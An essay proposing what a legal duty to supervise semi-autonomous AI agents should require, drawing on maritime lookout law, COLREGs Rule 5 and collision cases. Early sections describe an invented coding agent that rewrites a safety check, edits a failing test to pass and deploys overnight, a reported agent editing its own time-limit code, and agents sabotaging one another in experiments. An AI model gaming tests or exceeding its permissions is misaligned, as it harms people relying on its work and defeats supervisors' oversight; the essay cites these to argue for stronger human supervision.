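# What a legal duty to keep proper watch over a semi-autonomous AI agent should require

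## AI agents, ships' lookouts and the three standards of supervision

A duty to keep watch is a legal obligation to pay attention to something that can do harm while it runs, and to step in when it starts to go wrong. Seafarers have had such a duty for well over a century, and courts have made shipowners pay when crews neglected it. People who use AI agents mostly have no such duty. They leave software to work for hours on tasks with real consequences, and the law rarely specifies how often they should check it, how they should do so, or who is responsible if nobody does. Whether the seafarers' duty could work for AI agents depends a good deal on what an agent does while its user is elsewhere.

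### An agent at work overnight

A semi-autonomous AI agent is an AI system that chooses its own actions over the many steps of a task, while a person keeps the power to check, correct or stop it. Its tools set it apart from a chatbot. The working definition in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, calling outside services or sending messages to other agents. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes two parts of an agent. A language model interprets the user's goal and breaks it into a plan, and an "action layer" carries out the plan through files, databases and connected services. The plan changes as the agent runs into errors and gaps. A user who gives an agent a goal therefore also gives it discretion over how to reach that goal.

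Suppose a company sells software that runs the cooling in refrigerated warehouses. At 6 p.m. an engineer tells a coding agent to shorten the delay before temperature readings reach customers' screens. She gives it access to the code, the tests and the system that sends updates to live sites, and goes home. The agent finds that a safety check slows down every reading, and rewrites the check. A test then fails. At 1.40 a.m. the agent changes the test to make it pass, rather than fixing the code, and at 2 a.m. it sends out the update. The cooling in one warehouse now works from stale readings, and by 6 a.m. the food inside has thawed.

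The company here is the deployer, the organisation or person that puts an agent to work and appoints someone to watch it. The engineer is the supervisor, the person responsible for watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

The parts of this invented case have real counterparts. Yusuke Kaji, a manager at the Japanese internet company Rakuten, gives agents jobs that run overnight while he sleeps. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, he recalls that with earlier models, one wrong assumption at the start could ruin a run of five hours or a day, and only a person checking in would catch it. He finds that a newer model, Claude Fable 5, catches many such mistakes itself, though this is a customer story from the company that sells the model and should be read with some caution. Passi and Singh describe an incident similar to the altered test. When the software company Sakana AI tried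 an agent for scientific research, some experiments overran their time limit, and the agent tried to edit the code that set the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Sending updates to live systems is also one of the riskier things agents do. Anthropic had its Claude model score nearly a million agent actions for risk from 1 to 10, and deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6, compared with 1.7 for sending meeting reminders.

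Before she left, the engineer could have withheld permission to update live sites or set the agent to stop and ask first. She could also have arranged for an alert to wake her if it changed a test. During the night she could have read its log of commands, changed lines and test results, and interrupted it at any point. In the morning she could reconstruct what happened and reverse the update within minutes, but that would not refreeze what had thawed.

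Passi and Singh call these three kinds of work steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing. They also say that none of it is much use unless the supervisor knows what the system can and cannot do, can see its actions, can control it and has the chance to intervene in time. The last of these, they argue, depends on the others. A pause button does not help someone who cannot tell when to press it, and the altered test may be one line among several thousand.

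### What a court would ask in the morning

If the owner of the food has no contract with the software company, a claim will probably be in negligence, the law of careless harm. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken, and thereby caused a loss. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Using an AI system does not change these requirements in England and Wales. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted a legal statement on the subject, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton's summary of the statement, the ordinary principles of negligence are likely to decide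 claims for unintentional loss where no contract settles the matter.

Breach is the main difficulty. A judge would have to decide whether a reasonable company would have let an agent update live cooling systems at two in the morning while everyone was asleep, and would find little written law on how often a reasonable supervisor checks. Causation is also difficult. If the log had shown only that all tests passed, an engineer who stayed up all night reading it would have learned nothing useful, so her going to bed would not have caused the harm.

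### The watch on a ship

In shipping, the standard for breach is a single sentence, Rule 5 of the COLREGs, the international collision regulations of 1972. The US Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* reprints them in full. Under Rule 5, every vessel must "at all times maintain a proper look-out by sight and hearing" and use "all available means appropriate in the prevailing circumstances and conditions" to make "a full appraisal of the situation" and of any danger that she will collide with another vessel.

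Rule 5 requires a crew to keep a lookout at all times, by sight and hearing at least, and by any other available means that suit the conditions. The test is whether the crew know enough to judge the danger. The rule does not set a number of lookouts, an interval between checks or a list of instruments. A crew also cannot treat the written rules as complete, because under Rule 2 nothing in the regulations excuses a vessel, her owner, her master or her crew from neglecting a precaution that the ordinary practice of seamen, or the special circumstances of the case, may require. Rule 6 requires a vessel to keep to a speed at which she can still take effective action and stop within a suitable distance, so the less her crew can see, the slower she has to go.

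The people who carry out this duty are the watch. The word means both a stretch of duty and those on duty during it. Detailed rules for watches come from the STCW Code, the training and watchkeeping code of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. In the text that Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013) reproduces, there are three roles to tell apart:

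- The master has overall command of the ship and must make sure that the arrangements for the watch are adequate.
- The officer of the watch represents the master on the bridge and has primary responsibility, for the length of the watch, for navigating safely and obeying the COLREGs.
- The lookout must be able to give full attention to looking and listening, and may have no other task that could interfere.

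The officer also has the power to act, and must not hesitate to use the helm and engines when needed. If in any doubt, he must call the master at once, but he must still act first where safety demands it. Even when the master is on the bridge, the officer remains responsible until the master expressly takes over and both understand that he has. An officer must not hand over the watch if he believes his relief is unfit to keep it.

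Some of this applies easily to the warehouse company. The deployer's role is roughly the shipowner's, and the supervisor's is roughly that of the officer of the watch. The master is harder to place, since few companies name one person to decide whether the watch over a given agent is good enough. On the night in question, the engineer was master, officer and lookout at once, and she was asleep. Ships can sail through the night while the master sleeps because someone else is awake, with clear authority and a clear moment of handover. A maritime lawyer would therefore object to the engineer going to bed only because nobody relieved her.

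### Continuous, periodic and remote supervision

Under continuous supervision, someone watches the system the whole time it acts. Under periodic supervision, the supervisor looks only at set intervals, at approval points or when alerted. Under remote supervision, the supervisor sees and acts only through what the system transmits.

Continuous and periodic supervision are defined by when somebody looks. Remote supervision is defined by the channel through which they look, so it can be either continuous or periodic. The three standards therefore do not form a single scale of strictness with remote as the laxest.

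| | On the spot | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| **Continuous** | A lookout on the bridge of a ship under way | An operator ashore who keeps one ship's cameras and radar in view throughout; an engineer who follows an agent's log for as long as it works |
| **Periodic** | A duty engineer on call for an unattended engine room, who goes in when an alarm sounds | An engineer who checks on an agent at midnight, approves each update, or wakes to an alert |

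The definition of continuous supervision allows the person watching to change, as on ships, where lookouts work in relays and can change every four hours. It does require undivided attention, so an engineer with twenty agents running in twenty windows is at best a periodic supervisor of each. If software scans the log and the engineer looks only when it raises an alert, the human watch is still periodic, however good the software is. Approving every action also counts as periodic supervision under the definitions, with an interval of one action, but it can be stricter than a continuous watch because the agent cannot act until somebody has looked.

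Both standards can also apply to one system at once. The STCW Code describes the lookout as "a continuous state of vigilance", but the same officer on the same watch need only check course, position and speed "at sufficiently frequent intervals" and must test the automatic pilot by hand at least once a watch. The engine room may be left unattended for periods as long as a duty officer is immediately available and on call. The rules set a standard for each function rather than for the ship as a whole. A duty for AI agents could similarly vary by task, requiring constant attention while an agent changes live cooling systems and a check every few hours while it tidies up documentation.

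Place is a simpler matter for AI agents, because their supervisors nearly always watch remotely, even when they are physically close. An engineer sitting beside the machine on which the agent runs sees only what the software reports, such as log lines, changed files or a message that the tests passed. She has no equivalent of the bridge window, through which a ship's officer can check the radar against his own eyes, and neither do supervisors of most office and software work. A supervisor can sometimes watch directly when an agent's actions have physical effects. The agent actions that Anthropic sampled included some for moving containers of metallic sodium around a laboratory, and a person in that room could see where the sodium went, although Anthropic could not tell whether such actions were real or simulated.

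The words "remote supervision" in a statute or contract would settle very little about AI agents, because they describe almost every case and don't specify how often anyone looks. A usable duty has to specify the timing and the channel separately, because a failure in either can make the other useless. For example, watching a progress bar constantly is continuous supervision but nearly worthless, and even a complete, readable log would not have saved the food if nobody opened it until eight in the morning.

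### Why ships, and where the comparison may fail

Among the other trades that supervise machines, shipping is a useful comparison because its lookout standard is old, open-ended and thoroughly litigated. American records contain some 200 cases of collision involving a faulty lookout, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article written while the collision rules of 1890 were in force. The earliest, from 1833, involved a sailing vessel with nobody on deck but the man at the wheel. The rule behind most of those cases was even less detailed than Rule 5. Under it, a vessel was not excused from the consequences of neglecting a proper lookout, and judges worked out the rest one collision at a time. A legislature creating a duty for AI agents now would be in much the same position, because it could write down the aim but not yet the details.

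Shipping has also begun to adapt its standard to machines. In May, IMO (2026) announced the adoption of a safety code for maritime autonomous surface ships, the MASS Code. The code is not yet binding, and it leaves the master responsible for the ship even when he is not on board. Drafting it meant asking what a lookout is when the bridge is empty, which is close to the question about AI agents.

Four differences could still undermine the comparison. The most obvious is speed. Officers usually have minutes to judge an approaching ship, whereas agents in one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) flooded a shared job queue with programs that polled it 30 times a second. The second is number. A bridge team looks after one ship, but Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents working on the same code, over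 nearly 2,000 sessions, without active human intervention. Third, many agents are copies of one model, so they tend to make the same mistakes, far more than the officers of a fleet would. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently picked the same name for their branch of the code. That choice was harmless, but a bad decision can be repeated in the same way. Lastly, ships share a rulebook. When two power-driven ships cross in sight of each other, both crews know from the COLREGs which one must give way. When Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting orders to rewrite one program in three different languages, the agents took one another for saboteurs, locked each other's accounts and killed each other's processes. The behaviour is improving, and with the Mythos 5 model 98 per cent of such runs ended in a truce, but the agents had to negotiate each truce from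 scratch, without a rule on which should give way.

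## What courts require of a proper lookout at sea

Rule 5 took effect in July 1977, after judges had already worked out much of what a "proper" lookout means under an older, less detailed rule. In *Algoma Central Railway v. Cielo Bianco (The)* (1987), the Canadian Federal Court of Appeal called the 1972 regulations a new code and warned that they had made some older decisions obsolete, particularly on when a risk of collision exists. The older rulings on who may act as lookout and where the lookout should stand are still useful.

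When both ships are at fault, courts now usually divide liability between them by percentage. The percentages roughly show how badly each crew did, but they cover every fault that contributed to the loss, including unsafe speed and missed signals as well as a poor lookout.

### "At all times"

The best-known American statement on constant attention is a century older than Rule 5. On the night of 13 December 1865, the steamer Ariadne, bound from New York to New Orleans, ran into the brig William Edwards off the New Jersey coast and sank her. The steamer's only lookout had, by his own account, been looking the other way for three minutes, and he saw the brig only when the second mate asked about her. The brig's crew shared the blame because her starboard light was so dim that her own lookout doubted anyone could see it from more than two hundred feet away.

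In *The Ariadne* (1871), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed two lower courts that had cleared the steamer, and divided the damages. The steamer's own witnesses had said that a vessel without lights was visible at an eighth of a mile, or 660 feet, and the Ariadne could stop in about 400, so a competent lookout would have given it just enough room to stop. But the Ariadne's lookout spent three minutes looking elsewhere. At seven knots, the steamer covered more than 2,000 feet in that time, over three times the distance at which he could have seen the brig. The court held that the law requires "indefatigable care and sleepless vigilance", and that the requirement becomes stricter as a ship's power and speed increase.

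Courts have accepted few excuses for a gap in the lookout. When one schooner ran into another on Chesapeake Bay, the first schooner's crew explained that an accident had called all hands to a damaged mainsail. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Whitridge v. Dill* (1859) that this did not excuse the missing lookout. Having the right of way is no excuse either, nor is thick fog, since a lookout who can see nothing can still listen. Both points come from the U.S. Naval Institute article on American lookout cases. More than 70 per cent of the collisions it cites happened in clear weather. They are not a random sample, but they suggest that bad visibility is not the main reason lookouts fail.

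The duty has a limit. In 1882 a Maryland court refused to blame a steamer whose crew had missed an unlit sailing vessel on a dark night. An officer who swept the horizon constantly with good glasses might have seen it, but the court thought that was too much to expect.

### "By sight and hearing"

On the night of 11 February 2015, the container ship Ever Smart was leaving Jebel Ali, in the United Arab Emirates, along a dredged channel. Visibility was at least ten miles. Near the mouth of the channel, a laden tanker, the Alexandra 1, was waiting for the Ever Smart's pilot. As he left the bridge, the pilot told the master that there was a vessel to port and to take care. The master probably looked at the tanker once, assumed that the ships would pass port side to port side, and did not look again. His third officer escorted the pilot to the ladder and then went into the chart room to update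 the logbook. The master ordered full sea speed, and three seconds before the ships collided he said "what's that?"

In *Nautical Challenge Ltd v Evergreen Marine (UK) Ltd* (2017), the English Admiralty Court called the lookout on a ship that collided with a tanker "seriously defective". About four minutes before the collision, the tanker's lights would have shown the ship's master that the tanker was heading across his bows.

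The tanker's master watched the Ever Smart well, and can be heard on his bridge recording commenting on what she was doing, but he was at fault in how he listened. He overheard port control telling a tug, the Zakheer Bravo, to pass a mile astern of the waiting tanker, and thought the instruction was for the Ever Smart, although the speakers had named the tug and mentioned the barge she was towing. He realised that the instruction made no sense for the Ever Smart, because following it would put her in danger of hitting his own ship, but he did not call anyone to check. He kept expecting her to turn to port, and never made his own turn towards the channel.

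The judge, Mr Justice Teare, first put 80 per cent of the liability on the Ever Smart and 20 per cent on the Alexandra 1. After two appeals he changed the split to 70/30, for reasons unrelated to the lookout. Under his finding on hearing, a crew must listen for more than whistles in fog. They must also listen to radio traffic that concerns their ship and query any message they cannot understand.

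### "All available means"

A helmsman who loses sight of another vessel must use whatever means he has to find it again. One night in October 1989, the tug Spica was heading up Chesapeake Bay with a mud scow, a barge for dredged material, lashed to its port side. The scow blocked part of the helmsman's view ahead. He had seen another tug, the Patricia, about half an hour earlier but had since lost sight of it. He had radar but did not use it. He turned to starboard, towards the dredge he was serving, and the scow hit one of the Patricia's barges at a right angle.

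In *C.G. Willis, Incorporated v. the Spica* (1993), the Fourth Circuit upheld a ruling that put 75 per cent of the fault on the tug Spica and 25 per cent on the tug Patricia, whose helmsman had not signalled by whistle how he meant to pass. He had also not plotted the Spica on radar, but the judges did not count that against him because he had never lost sight of her and plotting could not have predicted her sudden turn.

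The duty to use "all available means" therefore requires a crew to use an instrument only when they could learn something from it that they need to know and don't already. The court may have been a little generous to the Patricia on this point. Judge Williams, who agreed about the radar but dissented on the rule for ships meeting head-on, pointed out that the Spica had stayed at a bearing of about ten degrees while the distance shrank. A steady bearing at a closing distance is the classic sign of a collision course, and a crew can confirm it by plotting.

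Courts can also count broken equipment against a shipowner. In 1978, the crew boat Coalinga rammed an anchored trawler in the Gulf of Mexico after two weeks without working radar. No statute required the boat to carry radar, so the District Court, E.D. Louisiana, in *Davis v. Superior Oil Co* (1981), did not treat the failure to repair it as a breach. The judge still weighed that failure against the owner when dividing the blame.

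Even working equipment is of little use if nobody has the job of watching it. The Ever Smart carried an automatic plotting aid, which follows an echo on the radar and calculates how close the other ship will come. In the English case, two senior mariners advised the judge on seamanship as nautical assessors. They said that the crew should have set the aid to track the tanker as soon as her echo appeared, and that a particular officer should have had this task. Three minutes of tracking, they said, would have been enough to warn of a collision. Nobody had the task, so the alarm that would have warned the master never sounded.

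### "A full appraisal of the situation"

The court in the Canadian case explained most fully what a crew must do with what they see. Before dawn on 14 November 1978 a bulk carrier, the Algobay, was leaving Sept-Îles Bay in Quebec as a larger one, the Cielo Bianco, was coming in. The Cielo Bianco's master and pilot were concentrating on a buoy they had to round. They had set the radar to a range of two miles when the Algobay was between two and a half and three miles away, and nobody noticed her when she came within range. The Cielo Bianco turned to port across her path. The Algobay hit a tug lying alongside the Cielo Bianco and crushed it between the two ships. The tug sank, and two of its crew died.

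The Cielo Bianco's fault was plain, but the Algobay's was harder to judge, because her master, Captain Carlsen, had seen the other ship from nearly three miles away. A large ship carries two white masthead lights, one forward and one further aft, which line up when seen from ahead and appear apart when seen from an angle. Carlsen first saw the lights well apart, which meant the Cielo Bianco was heading clear of his course. Over about eight minutes the lights drew together, so she had to be turning towards him. He assumed her crew had seen his ship and would let him pass. He carried on at increasing speed, and called her by radio only when it was too late to avoid a collision.

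The trial judge, who also sat with two experienced assessors, found Carlsen blameless. He thought Carlsen was entitled to assume that the other crew had seen the Algobay and would act properly, and that foreseeing the turn would have taken "something akin to clairvoyance". The Federal Court of Appeal disagreed. Rule 7, on the risk of collision, forbids assumptions based on "scanty information" and requires a crew in any doubt to treat the risk as real. Carlsen did not know where the Cielo Bianco was going, why her lights were closing or how fast she was moving, and he was not using the radar and radio that might have told him. The court held that he should have assumed a risk soon after the lights began to close and tried to call the Cielo Bianco. If nobody answered, he should have slowed down or stopped, because Rule 8 requires a crew to reduce speed when they need more time to assess the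 situation. The court put 75 per cent of the liability on the Cielo Bianco and 25 per cent on the Algobay.

An obvious objection is that traffic depends on people assuming that others will follow the rules. Busy harbours would come to a standstill if every master had to stop whenever he could not be certain of another's intentions. The court did not really answer this, but it criticised Carlsen only for his conduct from the moment the lights began to close. His assumption had fitted what he saw until then. On that reading, a master may expect good behaviour from another ship until he sees something that good behaviour does not explain.

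The duty to be vigilant is older than the 1972 regulations. In *The Continental* (1871), another vessel's wrong lights had misled a crew. The U.S. Supreme Court held that other signs would have made the crew suspicious if they had been "intelligently vigilant", and that the two vessels had to share the loss equally.

### Competent, undistracted, well placed and able to report

In *The Ottawa* (1865), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a lookout must have suitable experience, stand in the proper place, and be "actually and vigilantly employed" in looking. Later cases added a duty to report at once.

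A 1952 Canadian collision shows most clearly why a lookout needs experience. Each ship had only one man on lookout. The Kanawaka, a 76-foot fish carrier, was heading north from Vancouver on a clear May night with a deckhand, Ketill Nerheim, alone on watch. He was a science graduate paying for his medical studies, and apart from boyhood sailing and one trip as a ship's cook, he had only a month's experience at sea. The master had told him how far to keep from land and where to change course, and had asked him to call him at ten o'clock for a radio conference. The reception was bad, so Nerheim did not call, and the master slept on in the cabin behind the wheelhouse. Nerheim apparently did not know how to signal for the engines to stop.

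The lookout on the other ship, the Capilano, was her second officer, who had 26 years' experience as an officer on that coast. He watched the Kanawaka's red light for three or four minutes, decided that the ships would pass safely, and looked away for a minute or more. When he looked back, the light was green. He never saw the Kanawaka's white masthead light, although it was bright enough to be seen from five miles away. He turned to starboard, Nerheim turned to port to get clear, and the Capilano struck the Kanawaka near the stern and sank her.

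In *Prince Rupert Fishermen's Co-operative Association v. The Ship Capilano* (1952), the Exchequer Court of Canada held the Kanawaka two-thirds to blame and the Capilano one-third, although the judge found that the Capilano had turned first. He did not explain the proportions, but he traced the initial fault to the Kanawaka's master, who should have told the novice Nerheim emphatically to call him if another ship's lights came at all close or if he was in any doubt. Nerheim should also have called him without being told. The judge seems to have considered leaving a novice alone without a clear order to ask for help worse than an experienced officer's lapse of attention.

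Other courts have rejected as lookouts a steward who was not a mariner and a boy of 16 who had spent a few weeks on the water and was the only lookout in dense fog. The owner is responsible for such choices. In *Chamberlain v. Ward* (1858), the U.S. Supreme Court required steamship owners to employ skilled and competent officers, and applied this requirement to a second mate in charge of the deck as well as to the master.

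A lookout must also be free of other work. The U.S. Naval Institute article cites a federal court's definition of a lookout as someone "specially charged" with observing lights, sounds and obstructions. Courts found fault with a seaman who was also reefing a sail, and with a steamer that had its lookout haul in a mooring line while backing out of a pier in fog. They accepted men who kept lookout while sounding the foghorn, which hardly interferes with looking and listening. The Algobay case shows how quickly other work uses up attention. Carlsen had sent his first mate to the anchor windlass, so on the bridge he had to plot the courses, run the engines, sound the whistle, work the radio and watch the other ship. Near the end he blew the whistle to get the mate's attention because he had no time to pick up his walkie-talkie, and at the trial he could not remember what he had wanted the mate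 to do.

American courts generally wanted the lookout as low and as far forward as conditions allowed. In *St. John v. Paine* (1850), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the pilot house was not the proper place for a night watch. Another court blamed an ocean steamer in fog on Chesapeake Bay for posting her only lookout in the crow's nest, 100 feet back from the bow and 60 feet up. Judges made exceptions when heavy seas were sweeping the bow or spray was freezing on it. One writer who had stood winter watches on an open bow pointed out, as the judges had not, that a man that cold thinks about little except getting out of the wind and would have kept a better lookout behind a canvas screen.

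The lookout must then report what he sees. One American appeal court held that he must report any vessel that might affect his own ship's navigation as soon as he sees her. He "cannot speculate on the probabilities of collision", because that judgment belongs to the master. Having crew in a position to see is not enough if they have no orders to report. When the destroyer USS Bell stopped suddenly in fog outside Boston, a vessel following her ran into her stern. Two of the destroyer's crew were standing aft by the depth charges, but nobody had told them to report approaching vessels, and the court found the destroyer partly at fault.

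The number of lookouts a ship needs depends on the conditions. In *The Colorado* (1871), the District Court, E.D. Michigan, considered a collision in dense fog on Lake Huron between the Colorado, a large propeller-driven steamer, and a much smaller sailing vessel. The court said that such a steamer in such fog should have at least two men at the wheel and two competent lookouts who knew those waters. According to the summary in the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Colorado* (1875), the sailing vessel had well-placed, vigilant lookouts and was making no more than four miles an hour. Lookouts must also be well placed, however many there are. During the Spanish-American War, a cruiser sank a freighter in thick fog. The cruiser had four men whose only duty was lookout, but the court found the lookout insufficient because the two forward men were nearly a hundred feet back from the bow.

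### Helmsmen and small vessels

*The Ottawa* also held that neither a helmsman nor a master in charge of the navigation is a proper lookout. Taken literally, that would put nearly every small boat in breach, but courts have let the person steering double as lookout where he could see everything a separate lookout would have seen.

The Spica case applied this to both tugs, each of which had only her helmsman looking out. The Fourth Circuit accepted that the Patricia needed no second person, because her helmsman had a clear view and never lost track of the other tug. The Spica did need one, because her helmsman could not see past his own scow. To rely on this exception, the ship usually has to show that the missing lookout would have changed nothing.

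A vessel's small size does not lower the standard, though it can make it easier to meet. In 1906 a Virginia court excused a 61-foot launch with no separate lookout. Her pilot house was well forward with windows all round, other crew were on deck, and the collision happened in daylight and fair weather. On the 78-foot Coalinga, the master was steering with the engineer beside him in the wheelhouse, and both said they were looking ahead. But it was a moonless night, she was running at her full speed of 20 to 23 miles an hour, and she carried one deckhand fewer than her Coast Guard certificate required. The District Court, E.D. Louisiana, held that she had breached Rule 5 because neither man had the lookout as his job. It assigned 30 per cent of the blame to her and 70 per cent to the badly lit trawler.

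Courts have rejected other arguments for special treatment too. In *The Manhasset* (1888), the District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia refused to exempt ferries. An Alaskan court applied the duty to motor boats, and another court applied it to a US Navy submarine with very little room for anyone to stand on her bow.

### The same tests for an agent's supervisor

Each test has a rough equivalent for someone who supervises an AI agent. These equivalents are direct translations and don't yet account for the differences between ships and software.

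| Test at sea | Nearest equivalent for a supervisor |
|---|---|
| At all times | Somebody keeps the watch for as long as the agent can act, even when other work becomes urgent. |
| By sight and hearing | The supervisor reads messages and alerts from other systems as well as the agent's log, and queries any that make no sense. |
| All available means | The supervisor opens the test results, change records and live readings to hand instead of relying on the agent's summary. |
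| Full appraisal | The supervisor treats an unexplained change in the agent's behaviour as a danger, and pauses the agent until the reason is clear. |
| Competence | The supervisor knows the system well enough to recognise a dangerous step, and knows how to stop the agent. |
| Freedom from other duties | The supervisor has no other task during the watch that takes attention away from the agent. |
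| Placement | The supervisor can see what the agent is actually changing, and not only a progress bar. |
| Reporting | The supervisor can reach someone with authority over the agent at any hour, and calls before deciding whether harm is likely. |
| Helmsman as lookout | The person directing the agent may also be its only watcher, provided that they never lose track of what it is doing. |
| Small vessels | A one-person business may need fewer people to keep the watch, but it has to meet the same standard as a large company. |

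### An open standard and fixed rules

Rule 5 leaves the standard for a proper lookout open. A fixed rule, such as one requiring two lookouts, a radar check every three minutes and a set place to stand, would be easier to follow and enforce. The decisions give some good reasons for leaving the standard open, and also show the drawbacks.

One reason is that a fixed rule can miss the fault that matters. Besides Rule 5, Canada had fixed staffing rules, which required the Algobay's deck watch to include an officer in charge, one other person and somebody qualified to use the radio-telephone, not counting the master. The ship broke those rules. Yet the Federal Court of Appeal could not say that this had caused the collision, because Carlsen had noticed the lights closing and nothing showed that another lookout would have noticed sooner. His mistake was not finding out what the closing lights meant.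 Rule 5 covered that mistake by requiring a "full appraisal", and it is hard to see how a rule about numbers could have done so.

A fixed rule can also punish someone who did no harm. The U.S. Naval Institute article describes a Navy board that blamed a commanding officer for a collision because his quartermaster was doubling as lookout. It happened in broad daylight, and the commanding officer, the officer of the deck, the helmsman and the quartermaster had all seen the other vessel.

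An open standard such as "all available means" also covers new instruments as ships acquire them. A list written in 1890 would have left out radar, and one written in 1972 would probably have left out devices that ships carry now. But under an open standard, the duty grows without anyone voting on it.

The burden falls on people who have to act before they know how a court will rule. A trial judge and two experienced mariners thought Carlsen had done nothing wrong, and he learned otherwise more than eight years after the collision. Court decisions can also be hard to follow. In the Fifth Circuit's *Hal Antillen N V v. Mount Ymitos MS* (1998), the trial judge said that a cruise liner's crew should have kept a better lookout, both by eye and with their equipment, yet found no breach of Rule 5. The appeal judges called this "peculiar" but let it stand because the poor lookout had not been a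 proximate cause of the collision.

Dividing the blame adds more uncertainty. When the Alexandra 1 case returned to the Admiralty Court in *Nautical Challenge Ltd v Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited* (2022), Mr Justice Teare had to choose between a 75:25 and a 70:30 split, and he admitted that his mind had "wavered". According to a further High Court ruling, he chose 70:30. The two ships' losses came to about $11.8 million, so the five-point difference was worth nearly $600,000.

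Fixed rules are not always more certain, however, as the same litigation shows. The case came back to the trial judge because of the crossing rule, which decides which of two crossing ships must give way. He and the Court of Appeal thought that the rule did not apply to a tanker waiting for a pilot, because she was not on a settled course. The UK Supreme Court, in *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited (Appellant) v Nautical Challenge Ltd (Respondent)* (2021), held that it did, because two ships approaching on a steady bearing are crossing even if one of them is steering erratically. Jackson (2022), in *The Application of the Collision Regulations*, expects the judgment to become the leading authority on how to interpret the regulations. The supposedly clear crossing rule was thus disputed all the way to the Supreme Court, although nobody appealed against the findings under the vaguer lookout rule.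 This is only one case, and the Ever Smart's lookout may simply have been too bad to defend.

The better argument for fixed rules is that they help ships coordinate. Two crews who meet at night have a few minutes to make decisions that fit together, often without speaking, so both need to know in advance who gives way. They don't need to agree on how to keep a lookout. One crew can rely mainly on radar and the other on a man at the bow, and both can be safe. The COLREGs therefore seem about right in setting fixed rules for who gives way and an open standard for how to watch. National rules can then set minimum staffing.

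An open standard needs people who know what good practice looks like. English judges can ask the nautical assessors and draw on a long line of decisions. At one time the Admiralty Court heard a collision case almost every week. There is no comparable body of cases on supervising AI agents, and no agreed practice for an assessor to describe. If a legislature required only "proper" supervision, the duty would be far less certain in its early years than Rule 5 is today.

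## When a watch at sea may be reduced or interrupted

Rule 5 requires a lookout at all times, but the form of the watch can vary. By day, one officer may keep the lookout alone. Engineers may leave the engine room unattended and sleep. Nobody may leave the bridge empty at sea, although some governments and shipowners want to loosen the rules for the night watch. Someone who runs an AI agent overnight wants it to work the way the engine room already does, running by itself and alerting them when something goes wrong.

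### One officer alone in daylight

At night, the officer of the watch should have a separate lookout with him. In daylight he may be the only lookout, on three conditions, which appear in the National Maritime Center's *Standards Regarding Watchkeeping*, a US reprint of the STCW Code as it stood in 1995:

- The crew have assessed the situation carefully and established "without doubt" that it is safe.
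- They have taken full account of all relevant factors, including the weather, visibility, traffic, nearby dangers, and the attention that a traffic separation scheme (a set of one-way lanes for ships) demands.
- Help is immediately available to come to the bridge when any change in the situation requires it.

The crew must meet these conditions on each occasion, so a company cannot approve a sole lookout once for a whole voyage. The first two conditions depend on a forecast, which can be wrong within the hour if fog comes down or a fishing fleet appears, and the third covers cases where the forecast is wrong.

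The code also explains why the officer needs someone close by. It says that when a ship is on automatic steering, it is "highly dangerous" to let a situation reach the point where an officer without help has to break off his lookout to take emergency action, which leaves no one watching for other ships.

Short interruptions follow a similar rule. If the ship has a separate chart room, the officer may go in briefly for essential navigational work, but he must first make sure that this is safe and that a proper lookout continues. An officer who is alone would apparently first have to call someone up to take over the lookout.

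### The night trials of the 1990s

From 1991 the IMO let shipowners test whether one officer could safely keep lookout alone at night as well. About thirty ships took part in the initial trials. According to India Seatrade News' *Shipowners call for IMO to withdraw circular MSC/CIRC.733 prohibiting solo night watch*, the results indicated "at least the same degree of safety and pollution prevention" as the usual night watch. In June 1996 the IMO nevertheless told governments to stop the trials indefinitely.

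The IMO seems to have stopped the trials for political reasons. MarineLink's *"Watch" On The One-Man Bridge Continues*, an undated trade report, says that the IMO dropped them after pressure from several member states, then agreed the following year to continue them until the end of 1997. If this was the stop of June 1996, the trials resumed briefly before a later circular barred them again. Neither report mentions a collision or a bad result.

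The results probably could not have settled the matter anyway, because collisions are rare and there were only thirty ships. Even if all thirty had sailed for a year without a collision, that would have ruled out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one collision per ship every ten years, and no shipowner would accept that rate. Similarly, a few dozen trouble-free nights with an unwatched agent are too few for an AI company to show that serious failures are rare enough.

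After an accident in UK waters destroyed a container ship and her cargo and caused oil pollution, the British coastguard agency, the MCA, strongly advised ships not to leave the officer on watch as sole lookout in darkness. The MCA's *Bridge navigational safety and risk of collision* is stricter and requires a separate, dedicated lookout throughout darkness and restricted visibility.

Some crews still leave the officer alone at night. *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023), by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), reviewed 81 MAIB investigations since 2009 into collisions, groundings and contacts. In 20 of them, an officer had kept watch alone at night or in restricted visibility, or the crew had disabled the alarm meant to check that he was awake, or both. The figure does not show how much these lapses raise the risk, because nobody knows how many ships do the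 same and arrive safely.

The investigators' more useful explanation is that ships sail with crews at or near the minimum, and a seaman who spends the night on lookout is not available for maintenance the next day. Some crews put the maintenance first, and some falsified logbooks and records of rest to hide it. People will be under constant pressure to break a rule that requires a second person if their employer has not hired enough staff to follow it.

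### Asleep on the Olympus Camera

A sailor crossing an ocean alone has nobody else to keep watch and eventually has to sleep. In July 1981, Kai Granholm, a Finnish diplomat, left Newport, Rhode Island, for Portugal in his yacht, the Olympus Camera, on a voyage that would qualify him for a single-handed transatlantic race. On the fourth night, the sky was clear and there was hardly any wind. He checked that his navigation lights were on, scanned the horizon and saw no other lights. He then set a timer for thirty minutes and went below to sleep. Before it rang, the container ship TFL Express hit the yacht from behind, and he had to abandon the yacht three days later.

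In *Granholm v. TFL EXP*, the federal trial judge, Haight (1984), put half the blame on each vessel. The ship's crew had a duty to keep clear of the yacht they were overtaking, but the seaman on lookout missed the yacht's white sternlight. The collision rules require such a light to be visible for at least two miles. At 18 knots, the ship needed more than six minutes to cover that distance.

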